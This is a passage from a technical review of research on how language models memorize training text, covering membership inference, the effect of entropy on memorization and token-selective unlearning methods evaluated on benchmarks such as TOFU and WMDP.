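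The second number is a problem for any method that uses only the target model. If confidence means the probability of the actual token, ranking tokens by the target model's surprisal just reverses the order and gives an AUROC of 0.52. In this test, neither high nor low surprisal under the target model reliably identified the tokens that exposure had affected.

The 0.95 is less impressive than it may seem, because the prediction and the thing predicted are both drops in surprisal. It shows that exposure to a text affects much the same tokens in models of different sizes, but not that those tokens contain the knowledge people care about.

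A further test used 505 sequences that a model could recite and 1,024 controls. Tokens with a drop were about 7.7 times as likely as other tokens to begin a 20-token stretch that the model reproduced exactly.

The comparison works only if the reference model has seen less of the text than the target model. As the reference model saw more of the tested sequences, the corresponding ratio fell from about 37 to 1.4, and the AUC for telling memorized sequences from others fell from 0.92 to 0.49. In a small test, each of three suitable references (a matched model, one with a different random starting point and one trained on separate data) separated the sequences perfectly. A copy of the target model with random noise added scored only 0.58, so it isn't enough for the reference to differ from the target.

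Zhang, Shang and Li describe tokens with large drops only as candidates for memorization. Legitimate learning, forgetting, differences in model size and chance can all affect the drop. For example, some of their experiments compare the finished Pythia-2.8B with a reference version of the same model saved after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. That early version would still have had much to learn about language in general, so the drop also includes those gains.

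### Interfering with different kinds of token

The researchers also used the drop to reduce recitation. Their method finds patterns of internal activity typical of tokens with a drop, then weakens those patterns whenever they appear strongly while the model is writing. It doesn't change the model's parameters.

In a test on small models trained on arithmetic, the correction's effect depended heavily on which tokens it was built from. The unmodified models recited 34.6 percent of the memorized sequences. A correction built from tokens with a drop reduced this to zero, while one built from randomly chosen tokens reduced it only to 18.4 percent. One built from tokens that had become less likely left it almost unchanged at 34.8 percent.

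They then exempted different kinds of token from the correction, using Pythia-2.8B and the 505 sequences. Without correction, the model reproduced 111 of 200 sampled sequences.

| Tokens exempt from the correction | Sequences still reproduced exactly (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | 8.9 |
| Numbers | 8.9 |
| Names and other entities | 9.1 |
| Whitespace and punctuation | 9.3 |
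| Numbers, entities and function words | 9.9 |

Exempting names and numbers from correction made almost no difference, though it should have restored much of the recitation if recitation depended mainly on them. Exempting function words made almost no difference either, so the result doesn't favour predictable tokens. Each part of a recitation probably depends on the parts before it, so a correction at many different points can break it. If so, the experiment shows where someone can interrupt a memorized passage, but not where the model's knowledge of it lies.

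In most passages, no single token seems essential. When the researchers tested the effect of individual tokens in the 111 recited sequences, they classed 75.7 percent of the outcomes as redundant and only 3.6 percent as critical to exact reproduction. These categories are rough, and the uncertainty range for the 3.6 percent figure is 0 to 6.2 percent.

Breaking up the wording also doesn't necessarily remove the content. At the weakest setting in another experiment, exact reproduction fell from 53.5 to 24.8 percent, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning but not exact rose from 30.7 to 35.6 percent, by an automatic similarity measure. A test for exact copies alone would have overstated how much the model had lost.

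### Large drops in text that no model can recite

Training on a text can make it much easier for a model to predict without making the model able to recite it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found many examples of this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and a billion parameters, on random halves of collections of web pages. To decide whether a target model had trained on a page, they compared the target's surprisal on the page with that of 128 reference models, only some of which had trained on it.

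This is among the strongest known membership tests, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to their size. The AUC rose with more passes, from 0.573 after one to 0.797 after ten for a model with 140 million parameters.

The researchers then took a model of the same size, trained for one pass over about seven million pages, and picked out the 1,000 pages ranked by the test as most likely to be in its training data. Of these, 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each page and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. Even for the easiest of the 713 pages, someone would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success, or a chance of roughly 1 in 100,000 per attempt. That is 17 bits of surprisal, whereas the main threshold Cooper and colleagues use for extraction is at most 10 bits.

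A membership test measures how much training lowers a passage's surprisal, while the chance of reciting the passage depends on how much surprisal remains. Suppose training lowers the surprisal of a 50-token passage from 150 bits to 120. The 30-bit drop is strong evidence that the model trained on the passage, but the chance of reciting it is still negligible. A common licence notice might drop only 2 bits, from 3 to 1, and the model will then recite it half the time.

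The easiest pages to identify tended to be longer and contain rarer words. This supports the surprising-token view at the level of documents, as does the finding by Morris and colleagues that documents with rare words are the most memorized. Pages the model saw late in training were also easier to identify, which suggests that it had partly forgotten the earlier ones. If so, comparison with a reference model can reveal only what the target model still retains, and a document's effect on the finished model depends partly on when it appeared in training.

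These models were small, and Hayes and colleagues looked for extractable text only among the 1,000 pages with the highest membership scores. Their result doesn't rule out overlap between membership and extraction. A page that appears hundreds of times in a larger model's training data could easily be both identifiable as training data and extractable.

### Leaving out a document or a whole subject

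Comparing two models can reveal only what the reference model could not have learned. If its training data excludes one document but includes similar ones, most of the knowledge in that document will appear not to depend on it.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, demonstrated this with planted near-copies. They left 1,000 question-answer pairs unchanged and gave another 100 four near-copies each, made by replacing one token in the answer with a random one. They then further trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of the data. Of the models that did not see a given original, about 15 in 16 would still have seen at least one of its near-copies.

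| | Unique answers | Answers with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in loss from training on the original | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap between the model's answer and the original (0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

Copied answers scored about a third as high as unique ones on the counterfactual measure of memorization, but the models' own answers matched the copied ones about five times as closely. The researchers checked which training items had helped the models most with one copied answer. The original came first, followed by its four near-copies. They suggest considering how all the training data influences a text, not just its influence on itself.

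Liu and colleagues deleted passages that a model had recited from its training data, then retrained the model. It could still recite many more of them when they deleted only exact copies than when they also deleted partial matches, so the answer depends heavily on what counts as having seen the text. The share of passages still recited was similar for models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Researchers often treat a model retrained without the unwanted text as the ideal result of unlearning, but such a model may still be able to complete that text.

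For widely repeated facts, even deleting near-copies isn't enough. Suppose a travel page states that the capital of Germany is Berlin and gives a small guesthouse's phone number, which appears nowhere else. The table shows how the surprisal drop might change with a different reference model. The figures are invented, except for the 23 bits for a random seven-digit number.

| Part of the page | Drop if the reference lacks only this page (bits) | Drop if the reference lacks all text about Germany (bits) |
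|---|---|---|
| "The capital of" | 0 | 0 |
| "Berlin" | 0 | 10 |
| The guesthouse's number | 23 | 23 |
| German place names elsewhere on the page | 1 | 40 |

If the reference model is trained without one page, the comparison identifies the phone number as memorized, which is the right result for someone concerned about the owner's privacy. It misses "Berlin" because thousands of other pages contain the same fact. The comparison identifies "Berlin" only when the whole subject is left out of the reference model's training data. This token can be highly surprising to one reference model and entirely predictable to another, so whether it supports the surprising-token view depends on what the reference model was trained on.

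The experiment by Lin and colleagues is a real comparison of the second kind, although TinyLlama had probably seen some mathematics before. Further training on 15 billion tokens of mathematics turned about a quarter of the test tokens from surprising to predictable. This change came from training on the subject as a whole, and removing any single page would hardly have affected it.

But leaving out a whole subject can make the comparison pick out too much. The reference model would also lack the subject's ordinary vocabulary, place names and habits of phrasing, so these would all show a drop too. Someone who wanted to remove one dangerous procedure from a model might then select most of the harmless chemistry around it.

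Zhang, Shang and Li avoid this by requiring a reference model that knows the subject well but has had less exposure to the particular text. Such a model works for the guesthouse's phone number but would not work for "Berlin", because any model that knows the subject well already knows the capital.

A reference model for removing a subject should instead be trained on neighbouring subjects but not on the subject itself. Developers who filter a subject out of training data produce something close to this. For Germany, the reference would be a model trained on plenty of text about other European countries. It would predict a city name after "The capital of Germany is", so grammar and sentence structure would show no drop, but it shouldn't be able to predict which city. Building such a model would still be difficult, because many articles about France also mention Berlin.

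## Whether unpredictable text is easier or harder to memorize

If models mainly store what they can't predict, we might expect them to memorize unpredictable text more readily. Two studies that tested something close to this seem to disagree. *Entropy-Memorization Law* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models reproduce low-entropy text more accurately, while *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (Speicher, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that models take longer to memorize low-entropy strings.

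Entropy in these studies describes how varied a text's tokens are, not how uncertain a model is at a given position:

token entropy = −Σ f(v) log₂ f(v), where f(v) is the share of the tokens that are v

A string that strictly alternates between "a" and "b" has a token entropy of 1 bit, the same as a record of coin tosses, even though a model could soon predict every letter.

### How accurately models reproduce text

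Huang and colleagues gave two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo 2 7B, 100 tokens of training text and compared the next 50 tokens each model generated with the original. They scored each answer by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct it. Scores range from 0 for a perfect answer to 50 for a completely wrong one.

For single passages, token entropy and edit distance had a correlation of only 0.58 with OLMo-1B. The researchers attributed this to the small number of tokens in each passage, so they pooled passages with the same edit distance and calculated one entropy for each pool. The correlation rose to 0.97 for OLMo-1B and 0.95 for OLMo 2 7B. On the fitted line for OLMo 2 7B, entropy rises from 3.7 bits at an edit distance of 0 to 10.8 bits at a distance of 50.

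The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) takes this to suggest that "simpler, lower-entropy data is more easily memorized". But the strong correlation applies to pools of passages. In a revised version, *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (2026), Huang and colleagues call the relationship a "linearity" instead of a law and acknowledge that it can't predict how well a model has memorized a single passage.

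The size of the pools also affects the result. Models reproduce only a few passages almost perfectly, so the pools at short distances are small, and a small pool can't have high entropy. A single passage of 50 tokens has at most 5.6 bits, however unusual its words. When the researchers sorted the passages into five wider groups, the correlation stayed above 0.9, but most of the slope disappeared, with entropy ranging only from about 10 to 11.4 bits.

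Measuring compressibility with zlib, a standard compression program that also takes repeated phrases into account, did not confirm the relationship. The correlation between zlib's compression ratio and edit distance was −0.26 for OLMo 2 7B. A similar test on OpenLlama-7B gave −0.69, so the text that model reproduced best tended to be the hardest to compress.

The most serious problem is that the same correlation appears in text the model wasn't trained on. It was 0.97 on test questions published after OLMo 2's training data ended. One of these questions contained a table full of zeros, and the model came within two edits of the right continuation by writing more zeros. Low-entropy text is easier to continue whether or not a model has memorized it, so the correlation can't show which text models memorize best.

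Varied text may also be hard to recite. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model is less likely to memorize a continuation when many different ones follow the same prefix. If eight continuations follow a prefix equally often, a model that predicts them accurately gives each a probability of 1/8.

*Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer conflicting evidence on whether redundant text, whose words are largely predictable, is easier to memorize. The researchers tested Pythia models on about 10,000 sequences and reported that about 79 percent of the memorized ones had low redundancy. That would suggest unpredictable text is easier to memorize, but they conclude in their abstract that "more redundant content becomes both more memorable and more fragile".

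The formula they print doesn't settle the matter:

redundancy = 1 − (1 / log₂|V|) × Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

|V| is the size of the vocabulary. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so this score rises with entropy, and the most varied text comes out as the most redundant. The minus sign should be a plus. If the researchers used the formula as printed, their "low-redundancy" samples were the repetitive ones. If the sign is only a misprint, they were the varied ones.

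The finding about fragility has a simpler explanation. Disturbing the prompt lowered the scores of memorized samples by 0.6 and those of other samples by 0.01, but the other samples started with low scores and had little room to fall. The samples also came from a collection of sequences already known to be extractable, which makes them a poor guide to ordinary text. The study is not good evidence for either view.

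### How quickly models learn random strings

Speicher and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using random strings, which can't have appeared in a model's earlier training data. Each string had 1,024 tokens, drawn with equal probability from an alphabet of 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 letters. They trained models from the Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 families on one string up to 100 times and measured the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was right.

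Most of the models went through two phases. In the guessing phase, they learned which letters the string contained but not their order. Accuracy levelled off at the rate of random guessing, which is 50 percent for two letters and about 4 percent for 26. This phase took Pythia-1B about eight passes. In the memorization phase, the models learned which letter came at each position, and accuracy climbed towards 100 percent. Llama 2 13B skipped the guessing phase because it could infer which letters the string contained from about 100 tokens of context.

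Strings with small alphabets had much higher accuracy at the start of the memorization phase, but strings with larger alphabets later passed them. Pythia-1B reached 99 percent accuracy on a string with a 26-letter alphabet after 29 passes, but it had not fully memorized the strings with two-letter and four-letter alphabets after 100 passes.

To check whether alphabet size was responsible, the researchers made strings from a 26-letter alphabet in which "a" appeared more often than the other letters, so that their entropy matched that of the strings with smaller alphabets. The models again memorized the low-entropy strings more slowly. The order was the same when the random strings appeared among Wikipedia text, although memorization took longer.

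A random string drawn from 26 letters contains 4.7 bits per token, or about 4,800 bits in all, compared with 1,024 bits for one drawn from two letters. The models therefore stored nearly five times as much information in fewer passes. Speicher and colleagues argue that this rules out compression as an explanation of how models store strings. The result does show that learning time isn't proportional to the number of bits, but it is consistent with the compression argument, which limits how much a model can gain from each token, not how quickly.

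### How much models improve on guessing

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* proposes a measure, contextual memorization, that allows for what a model could have learned from other text. The researchers train one model on data that includes a string and another on the same data without it. They record the lowest loss, or average surprisal, that the second model ever reaches on the string. Memorization begins when the first model's loss falls below that level:

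contextual memorization = (lowest loss without the string − current loss with it) / lowest loss without the string

The contextual score is zero until the model's loss on a string falls below the lowest loss reached by a model trained without it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* defines counterfactual memorization by comparing the two models at the same point in training instead. Suppose that after five passes the loss is 0.9 with the string and 1.2 without it, and that the model without it later reaches 0.8. After five passes, the counterfactual score is (1.2 − 0.9) / 1.2, or 25 percent. The contextual score is still zero, because a model could get below 0.9 just by learning the language.

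The researchers trained Mistral-7B on artificial languages with known grammars. Entropy here describes how evenly a language spreads its probability over whole strings. The researchers compared the measures at the point where the model best predicted unseen strings. They also counted a string as memorized whenever its loss was below 0.2.

| Test for memorization | High-entropy language | Low-entropy language |
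|---|---|---|
| Loss below 0.2 | No strings | Nearly all strings |
| Counterfactual or contextual score above zero | Nearly all strings | A sizable subset |

The two kinds of test rank the languages in opposite order, although they use the same trained models. "Nearly all" is a weaker result than it sounds, because any score above zero counts, however small. The researchers also estimated most scores from unseen strings of similar frequency instead of retraining a model for every string.

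The order in which a model memorizes common and rare strings within a language can also depend on the measure. Under the fixed threshold, the most common of three strings counted as memorized after 6 passes, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. The other two measures reversed this order. A common string shares more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so a model can predict it well without training on it. In another language, the order did not reverse this way.

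### Two strings under three measures

An example with invented figures shows how the studies can reach different conclusions about the same strings. One random string uses two letters and the other uses 32, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time on the first and 3 percent on the second. After 15 passes, the model's accuracy is 58 percent on the two-letter string and 45 percent on the 32-letter string. However, it reaches 97 percent on the 32-letter string after 30 passes and on the two-letter string only after 90.

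| Measure | Two letters | 32 letters | Better memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after 15 passes | 58 percent | 45 percent | Two letters |
| Passes needed for 97 percent accuracy | 90 | 30 | 32 letters |
| Improvement on guessing after 15 passes | 8 points | 42 points | 32 letters |

The string drawn from a two-letter alphabet made 16 percent of its possible improvement in accuracy, while the 32-letter string made 43 percent, so the difference isn't explained by the two-letter string having only 50 points to gain. Which string is learned faster also depends on the accuracy required. If 50 percent were enough, the two-letter string would be faster to learn, because the model can reach that by guessing. Once the model had learned both strings perfectly, their accuracy would be equal, but surprisal would have fallen by 5 bits per token on the 32-letter string and by only 1 bit on the two-letter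 string.

This probably explains much of the conflict. Huang and colleagues tested finished models and did not subtract what the models could have guessed, so their measure resembles accuracy after 15 passes. Speicher and colleagues followed the models until they had learned the strings. The artificial languages are the best evidence for this explanation, because the order reversed while the models and text stayed the same.

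The studies also differ in how often the models saw the text. Speicher and colleagues repeated one string up to 100 times, whereas a large model may see a web page only once or a few times. That might be too few for the model to do better than guessing on an unpredictable passage. Unpredictable text may therefore be easier to memorize when it appears often and harder when it appears rarely.

### Why varied text may be faster to learn

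Speicher and colleagues suggest that short stretches of a varied string are more distinctive. In a 1,024-token string made from two letters, each possible run of five letters appears about 32 times, so the last five letters are little help in predicting the next one. With 26 letters, there are 17,576 possible runs of three, and most of the runs that occur in the string appear only once, so the model can use the last three letters to identify its position.

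Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They gave each letter a favoured successor, which was up to 64 times as likely to come next as any other letter, while keeping all the letters equally common overall. At the 64-times setting, with 26 letters, the favoured successor would follow about 72 percent of the time. The models guessed these strings more accurately, but took about as many passes to memorize them completely. Memorization speed depended on how varied the letters were overall, not on how predictable each letter was from the one before. Applying the result to surprising tokens is therefore risky, because surprisal measures predictability in context.

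*Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (Álvarez Lucendo, 2026) notes the apparent conflict over entropy and proposes that models memorize a text faster when a few tokens are enough to identify it. In one test, small models learned to produce 50 random tokens after a random prefix. Every prefix contained 240 bits, but the format ranged from 120 tokens with a vocabulary of four to 24 tokens with a vocabulary of 1,024. With 2,000 sequences, a prefix token from the smallest vocabulary matches about 500 other sequences at the same position, while one from the largest matches about two. The models learned fastest with the largest vocabulary.

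The 50 tokens the models had to produce were equally unpredictable in every case, so the difference must come from the prefix. Like Stoehr and colleagues' experiments on rare words, this suggests that a distinctive token can help a model recall text elsewhere in the passage.

Álvarez Lucendo also trained models on a mixture of Wikipedia passages and random sequences. The models memorized Wikipedia faster than random digits, but more slowly than random sequences from a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Álvarez Lucendo sees this as a problem for explanations based on entropy, but the more varied sequences were again faster to learn, as Speicher and colleagues would predict.

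Distinctive tokens did not have this effect in natural language. The models memorized Wikipedia passages with a unique token at a fixed position in the prefix no faster than passages without one. Ordinary prose may already contain so many clues that one more makes no difference, or the explanation may apply only to artificial data. The models had at most 24 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers, so larger models might behave differently.

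Tirumala and colleagues (2022), cited by Álvarez Lucendo, found that models memorize nouns and numbers substantially faster than other kinds of word. They suggested that these words uniquely identify training examples. The finding fits the view that memorized knowledge is concentrated in surprising tokens, because names and figures are often hard to predict. However, the words that identify a passage may not contain most of what a model has memorized about it.

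## Choosing which tokens to unlearn

When a model holds unwanted knowledge, developers can try to remove it with further training. If that knowledge is concentrated in surprising tokens, they should be able to target those tokens and skip most of the text. Experiments partly support this, but how training acts on the chosen tokens matters about as much as which ones are chosen.

### Raising the loss on the forget set

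Developers start with a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep. They then train the model to lower this loss:

loss = surprisal on the retain set − λ × Σ wᵢ × (surprisal of forget-set token i)

The minus sign means that training makes the forget set harder to predict. λ sets the overall strength, and wᵢ is the weight on token i. The simplest method, gradient ascent, gives every token a weight of 1 and often leaves out the retain set.

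Gradient ascent acts on "she" and "that" as strongly as on a name. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* reports that when it was used to remove a set of BBC news articles, the model's score on questions about the articles it should have kept fell from 0.55 to zero. Including the retain set in the loss raised the score only to 0.17.

Surprisal has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making the same tokens ever less likely. *Learning What to Forget* prevents this with a saturating loss, which replaces each token's term with p^β × ln p, where p is the token's probability. This term is smallest at p = e^(−1/β), or about 0.14 if β is 0.5, and lowering the probability further would raise the loss.

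### What the target model can't tell us

As in the four cases described earlier, a token to which the target model assigns low probability may be one it never learned, and a high-probability token may be either the memorized answer or plain grammar.

Most of the experiments use TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on the whole collection, then try to make it forget some of the authors. Koh and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave the key words of the answers an average probability of 0.957 before unlearning, compared with 0.415 for a model trained without those authors. The typical answer token therefore had a surprisal of less than a tenth of a bit before unlearning.

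One TOFU question asks about the professions of Carmen Montenegro's parents. The answer says they "both had respectable professions" and the father was an optometrist. "Carmen" only repeats the question, "respectable" is filler, and "Opt", the first token of "Optometrist", reveals the father's profession. The table applies several selection rules to these tokens, using invented probabilities.

| | "Carmen" | "respectable" | "Opt" |
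|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the target model (p) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Probability under a model trained only on the retain set | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| High-confidence weight, p⁵ | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Low-confidence weight, 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Combined weight, p⁵ × (1 − p⁵) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Difference between the two probabilities | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

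The high-confidence weight is largest for "Carmen", the token that least needs to be unlearned. Its real use is to slow the unlearning of a token as the model forgets it, much as the saturating loss does. The low-confidence weight is the closest to ranking tokens by the target model's surprisal, as Hu and colleagues do. It gives little weight to "Carmen" but more to "respectable" than to "Opt". The combined weight peaks at a probability of about 0.87, so it is largest for tokens that the model has learned well but not perfectly.

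Koh and colleagues weight each token by its predictive entropy divided by the answer's average entropy, reasoning that a name has many plausible alternatives and a function word has few. In their illustration of the Montenegro answer, the method highlights "Opt" and "Wait", the start of the mother's job. *Learning What to Forget* found that entropy also put weight on "respectable", "both" and "had" in the same answer.

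### Rules that look beyond the model's confidence

*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* selects a token if its two helper models give it sufficiently different probabilities:

|p₁(token) − p₂(token)| > γ

The best threshold, γ, was 0.8 for the news articles and 0.9 for TOFU. In the table, only "Opt" would pass at 0.8, and no token would pass at 0.9. Because the rule compares probabilities, it can select different tokens than comparing surprisals would. The surprisal of "Mortimer" dropped by 11.5 bits, but its probability rose by only 0.7, too little to pass. The method also acts on two tokens on each side of every selected token, to remove the whole phrase.

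The helper models can be simple. Tables of how often short word sequences occur, taking up about 20 megabytes, generally worked better than two language models with seven billion parameters each.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, need only one small outside model, DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT. They hide each word of an answer in turn and have DistilBERT predict it. They treat the words it predicts correctly as general and target the rest for removal. This is close to choosing tokens by their surprisal under a reference model. As an alternative, they prompt ChatGPT to pick out the unwanted words.

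Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, change the prompt instead of the model. They hide the nouns in the question and measure how far the probability of each answer token moves:

attribution = |log p(token, full question) − log p(token, nouns hidden)|

They rescale this score and the predictive entropy to between 0 and 1, combine them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and select the top 20 percent of tokens to unlearn. The attribution score may be high for the wrong words in some answers. Hiding "Carmen Montenegro" in the question makes "Carmen" hard to predict at the start of the answer. By the time the model reaches "Opt", her name has already appeared in the answer, so hiding it in the question may matter much less.

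*Learning What to Forget* learns which tokens to unlearn during training instead of fixing a rule in advance. It treats a token as worth forgetting if the model can forget it without getting worse on the retain set. Every token starts with a weight of one half, and training then alternates between updating the model with the weights fixed and updating the weights with the model fixed. The weights come from a linear function of the model's internal state, and a penalty keeps the share of selected tokens near a chosen level. The paper proves that an idealized version finds the right tokens if they separate cleanly from the rest and the developer knows what share of the text they make up. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in real text.

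### Finding the answer tokens

Two papers tested how well these rules pick out the tokens labelled as important in a TOFU answer. Both measured this with AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

Koh and colleagues found that the low-confidence weight scored 0.66, and that entropy beat every other rule they tested by at least 0.06. *Learning What to Forget* used different labels and found no such advantage for entropy. Entropy, low confidence and choosing nouns all scored 0.67 or 0.68. The high-confidence weight scored 0.33, as expected, because it reverses the low-confidence ranking. The learned weights did best, at 0.75.

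High surprisal under the target model is therefore a useful but modest guide to the answer, about as good as a list of nouns. Even this usefulness depends on the labels, since entropy's score fell to 0.58 and low confidence's to 0.54 when Koh and colleagues had a model extract the key phrases automatically.

Selections based on two helper models scored only between 0.54 and 0.63, which is surprising given how well Zhang, Shang and Li predicted the effects of exposure by comparing two models. This may be partly because a yes-or-no selection does badly on a measure of ranking. The two tests also measure different things. A model trained on the Montenegro answer assigns higher probability to "respectable" as well as "Opt", so a comparison of models should detect both, while the labels mark only the information that someone might want removed.

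### Forgetting and its cost

Finding the right tokens doesn't guarantee good unlearning. In *Learning What to Forget*, a one-billion-parameter model unlearned 20 of the 200 authors, and an AI judge then marked its answers to reworded questions. The net score below is the percentage fall in marks on the 20 authors minus the percentage fall on the others. The plain loss is the one used in gradient ascent.

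| Weights on the forget-set tokens | Net score, plain loss | Net score, saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens alike | not reported | 41.5 |
| Two helper language models | 27.2 | not reported |
| Two word-sequence tables | 39.7 | not reported |
| Predictive entropy | 39.4 | not reported |
| Low confidence | not reported | 60.7 |
| Learned weights | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Labelled answer tokens | 39.5 | 86.2 |

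With the plain loss, even choosing tokens by the correct labels worked no better than choosing them by entropy, and slightly worse than applying a saturating loss to all tokens equally. With the saturating loss, the correct labels more than doubled the net score, so choosing tokens well can help a lot.

The final version of the learned weights scored 78.1, the best result of any method that didn't use the labels. But that version also adjusts how quickly the loss saturates for each token. When both methods used the same saturating loss, the learned weights scored slightly lower than the low-confidence weight, at 58.5 against 60.7. Much of their lead over this surprisal-like rule therefore came from the redesigned loss.

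The low-confidence weight did not help on every test. On RWKU, which tests forgetting of real public figures, it scored 48.0, while the saturating loss with all tokens weighted equally scored 51.9 and the final learned method scored 58.7. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few points may be chance.

Unlearning can also spare ordinary language without selecting tokens. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set, scored 85.9 on TOFU with an eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 75.6 for the low-confidence weight and 91.7 for the learned method.

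Koh and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the unlearned model's behaviour to be statistically indistinguishable from that of a model never trained on the 20 authors. With models of one and three billion parameters, only entropy weighting and NPO passed. NPO is a gentler variant of gradient ascent that treats all tokens alike. Entropy weighting reduced the smaller model's general performance by 3.5 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for NPO. On a seven-billion-parameter model, NPO passed but entropy weighting failed.

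*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* found smaller gains. On the news articles, the best version of its selective method scored 0.20 on retained knowledge, compared with 0.17 for gradient ascent with the retain set. On TOFU, that simpler method did better on questions about real authors and general facts. After selective unlearning, the model also answered questions about the forgotten articles with strings such as "7 said said said noreferrer", whereas a model that had never read them would probably have made a plausible guess.

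### Hazardous knowledge

Choosing which tokens to unlearn may be harder in practice than it is with invented biographies, where most of what a model should forget is in a few names and dates. A dangerous procedure, for example, may consist of ordinary words in a particular order.

The closest test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Koh and colleagues adjusted each method until the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 45 percent to about 35 percent. With that adjustment, entropy weighting lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 53.0 to 36.5 percent, and gradient ascent lowered it to 39.8 percent. Acting only on named entities did as well as entropy weighting in biology and slightly better in cybersecurity, so entropy weighting's advantage on TOFU didn't carry over. The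 ten-point drop on MMLU is also a large loss of general knowledge for any of these methods.

Wu and Zhou report a better trade-off with Qwen-3-8B. NPO lowered biology accuracy from 75.9 to 42.6 percent and MMLU from 66.3 to 57.1. When they applied NPO only to their selected fifth of the tokens, biology fell to 40.8 percent, but MMLU fell only to 61.6. Selecting fewer tokens also changes the size of each training update, so the improvement may not come entirely from which tokens they selected.

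Their results give little evidence about entropy on its own. In a separate test on TOFU, they varied entropy's share of the combined score from 10 to 60 percent, and the model's memory of the retained authors hardly changed. That test did not include a version without entropy.

### Why other knowledge suffers

Zhou and colleagues found that models forget general words even when trained to forget only unwanted ones. NPO cut a model's general performance on TOFU from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied NPO only to words that ChatGPT had marked as unwanted, performance still fell by 74 percent, and the loss on the unmarked words rose during training. To prevent this, they had to train the model to keep predicting the unmarked words. All the tokens in a text share the same parameters, so unlearning some of them also changes the model's predictions for the others.

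Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (*Memorization Sinks*, 2025) studied which kinds of text are hardest to separate from a model's general ability. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories and repeated another 100 stories 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the memorized text. One technique removed the random strings with little damage but struggled to remove the natural stories. Another did more damage to the model when removing the stories.

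Random strings are surprising at every position, while much of a children's story is predictable. The experiment therefore suggests that surprising tokens may be easier to remove cleanly, which would be a practical reason to target them. However, it compared whole sequences, so it doesn't show that the names in a story are easier to remove than the words around them.

Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network, that ordinary training does not separate memorized text from general features. They propose building in the separation from the start. During training, each document activates its own small subset of a pool of spare neurons, and the developer deletes the whole pool afterwards. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, without harming performance on new text. The method requires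 knowing which documents are copies of each other, and it can't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to suppress recitation in a trained model without choosing any tokens. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they measured curvature, which is how sharply a model's loss rises when its parameters move in a given direction. A small change can ruin a memorized passage, so curvature is high when measured on that passage alone. But different passages depend on different directions, so averaging over many texts leaves these directions mostly flat, while directions that many texts use remain curved. The researchers therefore removed the flattest directions from three layers of OLMo 2 7B.

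The model's exact recitation of memorized training passages fell from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. Its average surprisal on general text rose by about 0.26 bits per token. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Accuracy kept (percent) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
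| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

Editing the model harmed its recall of facts more than its reasoning, and harmed its recall of rare facts most. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

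Recitation and factual recall therefore seem to share some mechanisms. The edit could help remove hazardous facts, which are often rare, but it would also remove harmless rare facts. The model would still be able to reason about hazardous material in a prompt. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* acknowledges that the edit can be heavy-handed and may miss some memorized text.

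### Does the knowledge stay forgotten?

The benchmark scores above come from models tested immediately after unlearning. Someone with access to a model's parameters could train it further, and even harmless training might bring some of the knowledge back. Wu and Zhou warn that unlearning only a small set of tokens may leave traces of the knowledge that such training could restore, but say they did not test for this.

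The warning is worth taking seriously. If a method changes a model's predictions only for the names in a passage, the model may still be able to recover them from the surrounding text. Liu and Mireshghallah also found that commercial models became able to recite copyrighted books after further training on other texts. This evidence is indirect, because those models had not undergone token-selective unlearning, but it shows that a model can retain far more than it normally outputs.

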